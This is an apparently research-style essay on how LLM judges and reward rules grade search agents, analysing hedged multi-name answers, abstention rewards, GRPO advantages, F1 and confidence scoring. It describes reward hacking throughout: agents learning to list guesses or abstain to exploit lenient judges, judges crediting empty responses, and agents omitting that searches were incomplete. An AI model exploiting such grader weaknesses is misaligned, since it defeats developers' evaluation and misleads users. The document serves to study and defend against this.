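Other text in the judge's prompt can also affect the score. *MARO*, the evaluation of question answering over Korean policy reports, found that unchanged answers received different scores when the prompt also included the system's working trace. Browsing judges are often given more than the final answer too. For example, Aji and colleagues' judge receives the complete response, including the agent's explanation. If browsing judges are affected similarly, a persuasive account of the evidence for Xiaohongshu could help "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" pass when the same final line would fail on its own. This is an inference from a different task, but it would be easy to test by grading stored answers with and without their explanations.

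*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that model judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer at all. This is a more serious failure than accepting a hedge, which at least includes the right name among others. It also shows that a judge may not compare the response with the answer key, even when it has been given one.

An agent won't necessarily learn to exploit every weakness of this kind. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which weaknesses training would exploit, and found that the model must already produce the faulty kind of answer. Empty responses may be too rare at the start of training. Hedges are more likely to be common enough, since Sadi and colleagues found unprompted hedges in about a quarter of their models' wrong answers. Most of those hedges expressed doubt rather than listing rival names, so before training, developers would have to measure how often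 a browsing agent gives such lists.

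## Judge instructions and output rules that require one answer

BrowseComp's judge prompt has no rule for a response that offers two answers, although OpenAI had published such a rule five months earlier in the judge prompt for SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Its judge grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Later benchmarks reused SimpleQA's judge prompt, and one of them changed the grade for a hedged answer.

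### From permitted hedging to a required choice

Under the SimpleQA prompt, a response may hedge if it includes the whole answer key and nothing incorrect or contradictory to it. In one worked example, the question is about the names of Barack Obama's children. The response "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is graded correct because it expresses doubt about a single answer. A response that offers three pairs of names joined by "or" is graded incorrect, even though one pair is right. By analogy, a judge should reject "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8".

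The examples are clearer than the rule, which depends on whether the response contradicts the key. "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" is strictly true if the app is Xiaohongshu, so a judge that reasons from the rule could accept the answer, even though following the examples would mean rejecting it. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grade on only two. They don't report how many of the 300 named several candidates.

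*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same hedging rule for questions on which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, and also gave no credit to a response with any internal inconsistency. If the correct answer is "8 players", a response that begins with 8 and later concludes 7 is incorrect. This gives the judge another reason to reject a response that wavers between candidates, but the judge may also reject a response in which the agent corrects its own mistake. The judge agreed with human graders on 98% of 100 answers.

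Haas and colleagues made the larger change in September 2025, when they revised the prompt for SimpleQA Verified. Under their rule, a response may mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, and the judge grades that one. If the response never commits, the judge grades it "not attempted". They therefore moved the example with three pairs of names from "incorrect" to "not attempted". They said they wanted to ensure that listing guesses brings no benefit.

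The new rule is more lenient than the old one. A list that doesn't commit to one answer no longer counts as an error, and "Most likely Xiaohongshu, but possibly Lemon8" should now pass, whereas under the old prompt even a hedged false statement is incorrect. The wording of a list also matters more. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is still incorrect because it asserts a wrong name, so "Xiaohongshu and Lemon8" should be incorrect too, while "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" is graded as not attempted.

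The revised prompt isn't fully consistent. One of its reasons for grading the examples "not attempted" is that they leave out the important information in the answer key, but the list of three pairs includes that information. To grade such a list as intended, the judge has to rely on a separate sentence about responses that don't commit to an answer.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, wrote a shorter prompt that avoids this conflict. It tells the judge to grade what the model "COMMITS TO". If the model states a leading answer, that answer counts as its choice, however uncertain the wording. If the model refuses to pick one, the response gets a separate grade, "no choice". They sent every response graded "no choice" to a second judge, whose verdict was final.

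### Finding the responses that confuse a judge

Haas and colleagues looked for unclear parts of the original SimpleQA prompt by having the judge grade responses from several models ten times each. They set the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to a high 2.0. They then read the responses whose ten grades varied most.

Four kinds of response often receive split grades: right answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find, and soft refusals or hedges. One example of the last kind is a response to a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. The response was that the series never gives an exact number but that he has been there for a very long time. The judge was unsure whether this counted as an attempt.

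The method is cheap and needs no human labels to begin with, but it only finds inconsistent grading. Suppose a judge accepts a hedged answer 95% of the time. All ten grades will then be "correct" in about 60% of cases (0.95 to the tenth power), and a single "incorrect" grade would hardly put the response near the top of the list for review. The method is most likely to reveal hedges that the judge accepts about half the time. A developer also needs to know about the hedges that the judge nearly always accepts, since those earn an agent the most reward.

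Haas and colleagues don't report how often the revised prompt still passes a list of guesses that doesn't commit to one answer. They do report the percentage of "hedged" responses, which ranges from 0.7% for OpenAI's o3 to 66.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. But this includes every response graded "not attempted", so it doesn't separate a list of guesses from a plain "I don't know".

### What "not attempted" is worth in training

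To turn the three grades into a training reward, the developer must give each one a number. The table shows the average reward for three ways of answering if the agent's three candidates have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 and the judge applies the rules perfectly. A correct answer is always worth 1.

| Scoring | Best candidate only | List of all three | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 0, not attempted 0, list counts as not attempted | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
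| Wrong −1, not attempted 0, list counts as not attempted | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong −1, not attempted 0, list counts as wrong | −0.20 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the SimpleQA Verified rule works as intended. The agent earns 0.40 by committing to one answer and nothing by listing several, so it should commit.

The second row adds a penalty for errors to the same rule. Answering with the best candidate now has a negative expected reward, while listing all three candidates earns 0, so the list is a safe way to abstain. It may even earn more on average than an honest "I don't know", because a judge might occasionally pass a list by mistake and give it a reward of 1.

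Under the original SimpleQA rule (third row), the list counts as wrong and the agent does best by admitting that it doesn't know. The original rule is therefore safer for this kind of reward, although the newer rule describes the response more accurately.

A larger penalty makes the problem worse. Under the penalty of 9 that Wei and colleagues discuss, any agent with less than 90% confidence in its answer would do better by listing several answers, and agents may rarely reach 90% confidence on browsing questions.

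GRPO makes even a small penalty dangerous. *EchoSpec* (2026) proves that if a group of $G$ rollouts contains $k$ abstentions worth 0 and otherwise only wrong answers worth $-\lambda$, each abstention gets an advantage of

$$+\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

whatever the size of $\lambda$. If two of eight rollouts end in lists graded "not attempted" and the other six are wrong, each list gets +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. *KARL* (2026) found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions had the most influence on how a model learned to abstain, and hard questions produce many such groups.

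In experiments by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, a small reward for abstaining led an agent to abstain on nearly every question. If the judge had graded lists of answers as abstentions, the agent could have earned that reward with lists too.

A developer can prevent this by giving lists their own grade. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) has one label for responses that state an inability to answer and another, "no single answer", for responses that give several answers or a hedged answer the judge wouldn't credit. The paper uses the second label for evaluation, but in training it could carry the same penalty as a wrong answer. A milder penalty wouldn't be enough. If the penalty were 0.5 for lists and 1 for wrong answers, the two lists in the group above would still get an advantage of +1.73, because GRPO compares them only with the other rollouts in the group and none of those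 abstained.

Another solution is to recognise only one form of abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) defines an abstention as the answer "I don't know". With this definition, a program can identify abstentions without a model judge, and a list of answers counts as an ordinary wrong answer. However, an agent that uses different words to decline also gets the penalty, at least until it learns the phrase.

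The choice of grade also affects benchmark scores, though less. Haas and colleagues rank models by the harmonic mean of the fraction of all questions answered correctly and the fraction of attempted questions answered correctly. Suppose a model gives 40 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 20 uncommitted lists. It scores 40.0% if the judge grades the lists as incorrect and 44.4% if the judge grades them as not attempted.

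### Rules outside the judge's wording

A developer can enforce a single answer through the judge's instructions, by restricting what the agent submits, or by processing the response before the judge compares it with the answer key.

With a single answer field, the agent writes its answer separately from its explanation, and the judge reads only the answer. This stops the judge from giving credit for a right name that appears only in the explanation. However, a right answer in the wrong format earns nothing, and the judge loses context that could show which of two people called Tim Cook the agent means.

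The final-answer field doesn't guarantee one answer, since an agent can write a hedge in it. In one of Xiao and Yu's tests, the agent had to name the director of a fictional symposium. It read one document supporting each of two candidates, then wrote on its final-answer line that the sources conflicted, naming both candidates. Across ten models, the share of responses that made no choice ranged from 3% for Claude Opus 5 to 89% for GLM-5. These figures include refusals that name nobody, and the test encouraged indecision by planting contradictory documents and allowing only three tool calls. But they suggest that some agents would give uncommitted answers at the start of training, when reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit.

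One model extracts the final answer from the response without seeing the key, and then a program or a second model compares that answer with the key. This prevents a judge from using the key to pick "Xiaohongshu" out of "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8".

Extraction of this kind helps even when the extractor ignores the hedge and always returns one name from the agent's three-name list. With a judge that picks the name matching the key, the list has an expected reward of 0.80. With an extractor that always takes the first name, the expected reward is at most 0.40, the same as committing to one name. If the extractor picks at random, it is 0.80/3, or about 0.27. An extractor with no information about the right answer can't choose better than the agent could.

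A strong model may know the answer to the question and pick the right name from memory, so the developer should tell it to return "None" when the response doesn't commit to one answer. Using this model also adds an extra call for every rollout and a new source of mistakes.

A judge can still see the answer key when extraction is separated from the verdict. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a judge extracts the letter of the chosen option in a multiple-choice question, and a program computes whether it is right. But the same prompt also asks the judge whether the response matches the target answer, so the judge apparently sees the key while it extracts. This can't matter much with lettered options, but if the answers were names, a developer would need two separate prompts to keep the key out of the extraction step.

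**The grader counts entities before comparing answers** and rejects any response that offers more than one, so a hedge inside the answer field fails too. This works only if the extraction step returns every candidate. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar prompt on mathematics problems to collect every answer proposed in a response. That prompt also lists each format of the same answer separately, so a grader that only counted the items would penalise "Xiaohongshu (小红书)". The main difficulty with the rule is merging aliases correctly. The rule also doesn't suit questions with several right answers, for which the *DeepSearchQA* (2026) grader instead lists any excessive answers.

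He et al. penalised long outputs, with no penalty up to a threshold and then a steady increase to −1 at a hard limit. A similar penalty on the answer field would discourage long lists and explanations, but it can't stop short hedges such as "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8". It can also punish correct answers that happen to be long, such as the 13-word film title "Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb". A ban on the word "or" would reject that title too.

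Counting the entities in an answer seems the best of these rules, because it targets hedging directly without restricting the answer's form. Extracting the answer without access to the answer key is a useful safeguard when the count fails. A length limit is useful only as a loose cap on extreme cases.

### Rewards for supporting evidence

A developer can also require the agent to show why its answer is right. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with citation-aware rubric rewards. Before training, a model splits each question into short factual statements with placeholders for the entities the agent must find. The Xiaohongshu riddle might become four statements: the app drew attention because of a US ban, its new users called themselves refugees, it topped the App Store, and its parent company is headquartered in Shanghai.

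A judge then checks each statement against the agent's final response in three steps:

1. The response has to name every entity in the statement.
2. The pages that the response cites have to support the statement with those names filled in.
3. The statement has to connect to the final answer, either directly or through other supported statements that share an entity.

The rubric reward is the share of statements that pass all three steps. The last step keeps an agent from getting credit for true facts about unrelated entities.

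Their training method, C-GRPO, combines this reward with the usual outcome reward. If $R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{R}_r$ is the rubric reward divided by the highest one in the group, the total is

$$R = (1-\alpha)R_o + \alpha R_o \hat{R}_r$$

Zhang, Lv and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.3$, so a correct answer earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for evidence, and a wrong answer earns 0 however well the agent documents it. They also tried giving the evidence reward to every rollout, right or wrong. Their smaller agent, with 4 billion parameters, then scored 13.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 17.5% when only correct answers earned the evidence reward and 14.7% with no evidence reward. In groups with few correct rollouts, some wrong ones with good evidence had received positive advantages.

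C-GRPO does not stop a lenient verdict, because the same judgement of correctness controls both parts of the reward. If the judge accepts "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8", the response earns at least 0.7. Suppose it earns no more than that because it never settles on one answer to which the evidence could connect, while a committed right answer earns the full 1. The agent with candidates at 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 then gains by listing all three when

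$$0.7 \times a \times 0.80 > 0.40$$

so the break-even acceptance rate, $a$, rises from 50% to about 71%. This helps against a moderately lenient judge but not against one that accepts nearly every list. If the evidence judge also picks out Xiaohongshu as the intended answer, the list can earn the full reward and the rate falls back to 50%. And when a hedged answer is the only accepted one in a group of eight, it gets the same advantage whether it earns 0.7 or 1.

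The method may still reduce hedging indirectly. Agents trained only on outcomes tended to settle on an answer after checking the last few clues in a question. On a set of BrowseComp questions, the larger C-GRPO agent supported and connected an average of 5.2 of about 10 statements, compared with 4.0 for the agent trained only on outcomes. An agent that checks more clues should rule out more rival answers and so have less reason to hedge. Zhang, Lv and colleagues didn't measure hedged answers, so this effect is untested.

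The first step in C-GRPO, in which a judge names the entities in a response, could provide a more direct remedy. The judge sees the question and the final response but not the answer key, and it returns an empty value if the response doesn't explicitly identify an entity. People who checked 128 of its decisions found 97.7% of them correct, although the decisions came from only ten rollouts. C-GRPO uses the result only for the evidence reward. A developer could make the whole reward depend on this result, so that a response without one identifiable answer earns 0 instead of 0.7.

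### Eight responses under three rules

The next table applies three rules to invented responses to the Xiaohongshu riddle. The SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified judges read the explanation and the answer field together. Under the one-field rule, the grader reads only the answer field. It rejects any answer that names more than one entity and compares the rest with the answer key.

All the verdicts are inferred from the rules, since nobody has published grades for these responses. A dagger (†) marks verdicts that also follow a closely matching example in the judge's prompt.

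| Explanation | Answer field | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | One field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It fits every clue." | "Xiaohongshu (小红书)" | Correct† | Correct† | Correct |
| "Lemon8 fails the Shanghai clue." | "Xiaohongshu" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "The app is Lemon8. No, its owner is in Beijing." | "Xiaohongshu" | Unclear | Correct | Correct |
| "The evidence is thin." | "Probably Xiaohongshu, but I'm not sure" | Correct† | Correct† | Correct |
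| "It could also be Lemon8." | "Xiaohongshu" | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| "One app fits better." | "Most likely Xiaohongshu, possibly Lemon8" | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| "Both apps seem to fit." | "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" | Incorrect† | Not attempted† | Incorrect |
| "No page gives a name." | "A Chinese social media app" | Not attempted† | Not attempted† | Incorrect |

All three rules accept the alias in brackets and the rejected candidate, which an overly strict judge might mistake for hedges. They also accept the plain expression of doubt.

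The SimpleQA rule doesn't make clear how to grade the late commitment in the third row, because the response contains a false statement that the agent later withdraws. Under the inconsistency rule that Pham and colleagues added, the response would probably count as incorrect. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) settles such cases by telling the judge to ignore wrong claims that a clear final answer supersedes. That seems right for browsing agents, since developers want them to reject a candidate when checking another clue rules it out.

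The SimpleQA Verified rule is the most tolerant of alternatives. An agent can mention Lemon8 as a possibility without losing credit, but in principle it gains nothing by doing so, because only its main answer counts. If the agent named Lemon8 as most likely and Xiaohongshu as possible, all three rules should reject the response, but the judge might match Xiaohongshu to the answer key and give credit anyway. The one-field rule avoids this risk, but it also rejects "Most likely Xiaohongshu, possibly Lemon8", which a user might have found helpful. The agent can still mention Lemon8 in its explanation.

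### Whether the rules punish honest uncertainty

One could object that an agent which has narrowed the options to two apps should report both. If the rules force it to choose one, it may learn to sound sure when it isn't, and the user loses a useful warning.

The agent can express its doubt in a separate confidence field, as BrowseComp's response format allows. For example, it could answer "Xiaohongshu", state a confidence of 40% and discuss Lemon8 in the explanation. The user then gets a main answer, a warning and an alternative, while the grader compares only one name with the answer key.

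Numbers also seem to carry more information than hedging words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) converted words such as "probably" into confidence scores, then measured how often a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one, for both words and numbers. The table shows the results for two models that were either told to hedge when unsure or asked for a number. A result of 50% is no better than chance.

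| Question set | GPT-5 mini, words | GPT-5 mini, number | gpt-oss-120b, words | gpt-oss-120b, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 81% | 81% | 56% | 73% |
| NQ-Open | 60% | 74% | 68% | 71% |
| PopQA | 67% | 79% | 72% | 74% |

A confidence number that ranks answers well can still be too high or too low. On NQ-Open and PopQA, both models' stated confidence was further from their actual accuracy than the scores for their hedging words were. Wei and colleagues found that the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. A confidence field therefore needs its own reward, because otherwise the agent has no reason to fill it in accurately.

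A common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Let $y$ be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, let $c$ be the stated confidence, and let the reward be

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

If the judge accepts the answer with probability $p$, the agent maximizes its average reward by stating $c = p$, which gives $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. The agent with candidates at 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 averages 0.16 by giving its best candidate with 40% confidence, and 0.06 by giving the second with 25%. It never needs to abstain, because its average reward is never negative when it states its confidence honestly, even if that confidence is low.

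The confidence term must not outweigh the reward for being right, a condition that *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives. If a right answer earned only 0.5 with the same Brier penalty, an agent that had a 10% chance of being right and stated 10% confidence would average 0.05 − 0.09, or −0.04. It could earn 0 instead by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

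A confidence reward also doesn't remove the incentive to list several answers. If the judge accepts every list that contains the right name, the same agent can list all three candidates, state 80% confidence and earn 0.64 on average instead of 0.16. The developer still needs a rule that limits the answer field to one entity.

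## Rewarding answers when a question has several correct ones

A grader that rejects every response with two entities also penalizes an agent that has found two right answers. In *A²SEARCH*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) use the example of who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, released music on more than one label, so Warner Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment are both defensible answers, but the answer key lists only Warner.

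"Sony Music Entertainment" therefore fails, as does an answer naming both companies if the grader allows only one. If four of eight rollouts end in "Warner Music Group" and four in "Sony Music Entertainment", GRPO gives the first four an advantage of +1.00 and the other four −1.00, even if the searches were equally good, so the agent learns only which answer the question writer had in mind.

When an answer names both companies, both can be correct at once, unlike the alternatives in "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8". The wording doesn't reliably show whether an agent is hedging, since an agent that is guessing can write "and" as easily as "or". A developer can instead put every correct answer in the key and score the agent's list against it.

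### Finding the missing answers

Zhang, Niu and colleagues built an automatic pipeline that adds right answers to the keys of existing training questions. They used 49,938 questions from Natural Questions and from MuSiQue and 2Wiki, two sets whose questions take several steps to answer. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Sample attempts. Five search agents tried each question 16 times, for about 3.99 million attempts in total.
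2. Collect alternative answers. A model judge removed answers that matched the key, and a program removed duplicates. The pipeline also dropped all of an agent's attempts at a question if none of them had matched the key, on the assumption that the agent couldn't solve it. About 209,000 attempts remained.
3. Verify the answers against evidence. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI read each attempt and decided whether the passages it had retrieved supported its answer.
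4. Add the answers to the key. One of those four models then grouped different names for the same answer, so that each group became one new answer with its aliases.

The pipeline kept an answer if at least three of the four models marked it as supported. Two of the researchers checked 100 accepted answers at each threshold to choose this one.

| Votes required | Attempts kept | Answers that people judged valid |
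|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,986 | 64% |
| 2 | 36,096 | 79% |
| 3 | 19,529 | 96% |
| 4 | 9,655 | 99% |

If the pipeline had required only one vote, more than a third of the answers it accepted would have been wrong, and the agent could have earned reward for them throughout training. With three votes, the pipeline found alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions, including 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, 19.3% from Natural Questions and 7.2% from 2Wiki.

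The pipeline can add answers to a key but can't correct a wrong answer already in it. Good agents may never give that wrong answer, in which case the second step discards their correct ones. For 13.2% of the questions, none of the 80 attempts matched the key. Many of these questions may just be hard, but they also include any with a wrong key answer that no agent gave.

Some alternatives are the same answer at different levels of detail. One test question asks where an Ottoman sultan died. The key has "Constantinople", and the trained agent also found "Çırağan Palace", which is in Constantinople. If a training key listed these as separate answers, the agent would have to give both to earn full marks. The weights Yona and colleagues proposed for levels of detail would suit this case better.

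### When a second guess raises answer-level F1

Once a key holds several answers, the developer needs a score for lists. Zhang, Niu and colleagues used answer-level F1, which counts whole answers, whereas token F1 counts words. If a response gives $s$ answers, of which $h$ are right, and the key holds $g$ answers, precision is $h/s$, recall is $h/g$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{s+g}$$

When the answer key lists both companies, answering "Warner Music Group" alone scores 0.67 and naming both scores 1, which gives the agent a reason to look for the second answer. Naming Warner and a wrong company scores 0.50.

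When a question has only one right answer, a list of $k$ names that contains it scores $2/(k+1)$, as a comma-separated list of one-word names does under token F1. Adding a second name therefore raises the expected score under the same condition, $p_2 > p_1/2$, and the agent with candidates at 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 again does best with two names (0.433, against 0.40 for one or three). Writing "or" between the names no longer lowers the score, because only whole answers count.

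More generally, if the number of right answers is fixed, adding a name raises expected F1 when the name's probability of being right is more than half the current expected F1. This threshold is therefore lowest on the hardest questions. An agent with an expected F1 of 0.10 raises it by adding any name with more than a 5% chance of being right.

F1 limits how much an agent can gain by listing several guesses. When a question has one right answer, the expected reward for a list of $k$ names is at most $2k/(k+1)$ times that of the best single guess, which is always less than double. With a judge that accepts every list containing the right name, it can be up to $k$ times as high.

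### What A²Search's agents learned

The reward that Zhang, Niu and colleagues used is more generous to lists than plain F1:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the format is valid but no answer is right} \\ 1-\alpha(1-F_1) & \text{if at least one answer is right} \end{cases}$$

They set $\alpha = 0.4$. When a question has one right answer, a list of two names that includes it earns a reward of 0.87, and a list of any length that includes it earns more than 0.60. The example agent's average reward is 0.46 when it gives one name, 0.60 when it gives two and 0.66 when it gives all three.

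Giving a second name increases the expected reward when $p_2/p_1$ is greater than $\alpha/(2.7-\alpha)$. The table lists this threshold alongside the results Zhang, Niu and colleagues got when they trained their agent with three values of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | A second name pays if its probability exceeds | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% of the first name's | The number of answers rose rapidly |
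| 0.4 | 17% of the first name's | The agent settled on a moderate number |
| 0.8 | 42% of the first name's | The agent gave nearly always one answer |

This is unusually direct evidence that search agents learn to list guesses when the reward favours it. Zhang, Niu and colleagues attribute the result at $\alpha = 0.2$ to the agent listing many answers to make sure that one matched. The strictest setting also had a drawback, because the agent gave nearly one answer per question even though a fifth of the training questions had more than one correct answer.

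Even at 0.4, some of the lists look like hedges. Zhang, Niu and colleagues estimated how many test questions have alternative answers by applying their checks to other agents' attempts. The 7-billion-parameter agent gave several answers about twice as often.

| Question set | Questions with a verified alternative | Questions to which the agent gave several answers |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 19.7% | 47.1% |
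| HotpotQA | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| 2Wiki | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| Natural Questions | 12.7% | 25.8% |
| TriviaQA | 7.0% | 15.4% |

The estimate is rough and probably misses some real alternatives, so not all of the difference is hedging. But the agent's prompt allowed at most three answers, and 6.9% of its responses on MuSiQue had more. The published averages imply that those responses contained about 11 answers each, and few questions with a short stored answer have that many correct ones.

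The main results are hard to interpret for the same reason. On four sets of multi-step questions, the agent averaged 48.4% on answer-level F1. An agent trained on the same questions with their original answer keys averaged 44.4%, and ReSearch-32B, an earlier agent more than four times as large, averaged 46.2%. These test sets store only one answer per question, so giving a second answer raises the chance of a match whether or not the agent has recognised an ambiguity.

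AmbigQA is a better test. Its questions come from Natural Questions, and human annotators added the other correct answers they found, for an average of 2.1 answers per question. The table gives answer-level F1 for three agents of the same size.

| Training | AmbigQA | Four multi-step sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original keys | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| AmbigQA's own training questions | 47.5% | 31.1% |
| Keys extended by the pipeline | 48.1% | 48.4% |

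The pipeline's keys worked at least as well on AmbigQA as keys that people wrote for that task. The pipeline's training data included 15,000 questions from Natural Questions, so the transfer is less distant than it may sound. The agent trained on AmbigQA had a low multi-step score, but this is weak evidence about AmbigQA's keys, because AmbigQA consists mostly of simpler, one-step questions.

### Recording missing and extra answers separately

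Google researchers published *DeepSearchQA*, a benchmark of 900 questions, in January 2026. Some of the questions have a single answer, but most require a list, such as every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the answer key and a label for the type of question. It marks each expected answer as present or absent, then lists any other answers in a separate field as excessive. If the question is about Australia's capital and the agent writes "Canberra or Sydney", the judge should mark Canberra as present and list Sydney as excessive. This keeps a record of the second name, which a judge using BrowseComp's prompt can leave out by extracting only the name that matches the key.

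The judge still has to tell answers from names that the agent mentions for another reason. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, uses a similar grader. One test question was which of four bank chiefs had held the job longest. The response gave "Jamie Dimon" as the answer and included the other three chiefs' starting dates for comparison. It scored 1.00, so the judge didn't count those three as extra answers.

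*DeepSearchQA* reports average precision, recall and F1, and sorts each response into one of four classes. The table illustrates the classes with a question asking for the planets of the Solar System.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | All the right answers and no others | The eight planets |
| Fully incorrect | None of the right answers | Pluto and Ceres |
| Partially correct | Some of the right answers, with or without wrong ones | Seven of the planets |
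| Correct with extraneous answers | All the right answers and at least one wrong one | The eight planets and Pluto |

For single-answer questions, the benchmark counts a response with several candidates as a failure, even if one is right, so the paper describes F1 on these questions as always 1 or 0. But its formula gives "Canberra or Sydney" a precision of one half and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. A developer who copies the formula into a training reward has to add a rule that scores such responses as 0, or the agent will again gain by adding a second name.

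The next table gives the benchmark's January 2026 results for five systems. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows what share of the responses that found every right answer also gave extra answers.

| System | Fully correct | Correct with extraneous answers | Extra answers among complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.09% | 10.30% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.18% | 8.12% | 11.1% |
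| o3 Deep Research | 44.24% | 11.74% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.92% | 5.90% | 18.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.78% | 1.89% | 12.9% |

The weakest system has the lowest rate of extraneous answers mainly because it rarely finds all the correct ones. Among responses that include every correct answer, its rate is close to that of the best system.

These rates are an imprecise measure of hedging. The class includes both "Canberra or Sydney" and a list of planets with Pluto on it, which might be an honest mistake about what belongs on the list. It leaves out padded lists that miss a right answer, because those count as partially correct.

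Accuracy has risen since January. As of August 14, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had given a complete list with no extras for 77.0% of questions in OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* runs, although it could read only search excerpts, not whole pages. In July, Moonshot reported an F1 of 95.0 for its model Kimi K3, according to the *DeepSearchQA* page on the site LLM Reference. Neither result comes with a rate of extraneous answers. Under the plain formula, a model could score an F1 of 95.0 while hedging with two names in up to 15% of its responses, because each hedged response would lose only a third of its marks.

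### All-or-nothing scores and penalties for each error

OpenRouter gives 1 point if a response contains every expected answer and no extras, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the average reward under this rule, under F1, and under a score that adds 1 for each right answer and subtracts 0.5 for each wrong one. In this example, the question has one right answer, and the agent's candidates have the usual probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15.

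| Score | One name | Two names | Three names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-level F1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| All or nothing | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.5 per wrong name | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.30 |

Both alternatives favour the single name. But on questions that ask for lists, the all-or-nothing rule gives no credit for a partly correct answer. One of OpenRouter's examples asks which universities appear in three rankings. The agent found Harvard and Yale but missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford, so it scored 0, whereas it would have scored 0.57 under F1.

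This matters more in training than on a benchmark. If eight rollouts each find between two and four of the five universities, the all-or-nothing rule gives every rollout 0, so their GRPO advantages are all zero and the group provides no training signal. F1 gives 0.57 for two universities, 0.75 for three and 0.89 for four, so the more complete searches get positive advantages.

F1 also gives an agent less reason to guess when it already has most of a list. Suppose an agent is sure of four answers and doesn't know whether a fifth candidate belongs. If it does belong, including it scores 1 and leaving it out scores 0.89. If it doesn't, the two scores are reversed. Adding the candidate therefore raises the expected score only if it is more likely than not to be right, a much higher threshold than F1 sets for an agent guessing at a single hard answer.

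Subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer also gives partial credit, and it lets the developer choose the probability of being correct above which a candidate is worth listing. With a penalty of 0.5, that threshold is one third, whatever else is on the list. But an agent with no candidate above the threshold gets the highest expected score by submitting an empty list, which could teach it early in training to give up. The simplest combination is an all-or-nothing score for questions that ask for one thing and F1 for questions that ask for a list.

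### How complete agents' lists are

An agent can score badly on a list because it adds wrong answers or because it stops too soon. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tests for both with tasks that require an agent to find every document that meets a condition, such as every medical paper that reports a certain drug reaction. Its ten collections are fixed, with about 4,700 to 291,000 documents each. This makes the answer keys more complete than they could be on the open web, though some labels are wrong.

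Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average F1 of 64.4%. It found 81.9% of the correct documents, and 60.9% of the documents it returned were correct. GPT-6.1-Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex, had slightly better precision, at 64.9%, but found only 62.8% of the correct ones. On small samples of 100 documents, half of them correct, all the agents tested scored above 92%, so they could usually judge a document they were given.

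The GPT models mostly wrote search rules and applied them with a program, so they never read most of the text. GPT-6.1-Sol's recall fell from 80% on collections a tenth of the full size to 48.4% on the full collections. Opus 5.5 divided the documents among copies of a smaller model, which cost far more. A simple program that had a cheap model read everything reached 80.8% recall, almost the same as Opus 5.5's, at about a tenth of the cost. However, its precision was only 43.5%.

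In one run, Opus 5.5 made a choice that resembles hedging. Its helpers had labelled 5,161 documents "uncertain", and it checked 30 of them before adding them all to its answer. The final answer had a recall of 79.7% and a precision of 54.9%, which give an F1 of 65.0%. Adding a batch raises F1 if the share of correct documents in it is more than half the current F1, so this batch raised the score if more than about a third of its documents were right. F1 can therefore reward an agent for submitting thousands of documents that it hasn't checked.

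The user would at least want to know that the search was incomplete. In 184 of 200 runs with the GPT models, the final message never acknowledged this. Opus 5.5 did so in 72 of 100 runs. None of the list scores above rewards such a warning, so a developer who wants one has to reward it separately.

### Telling the agent how many answers to give

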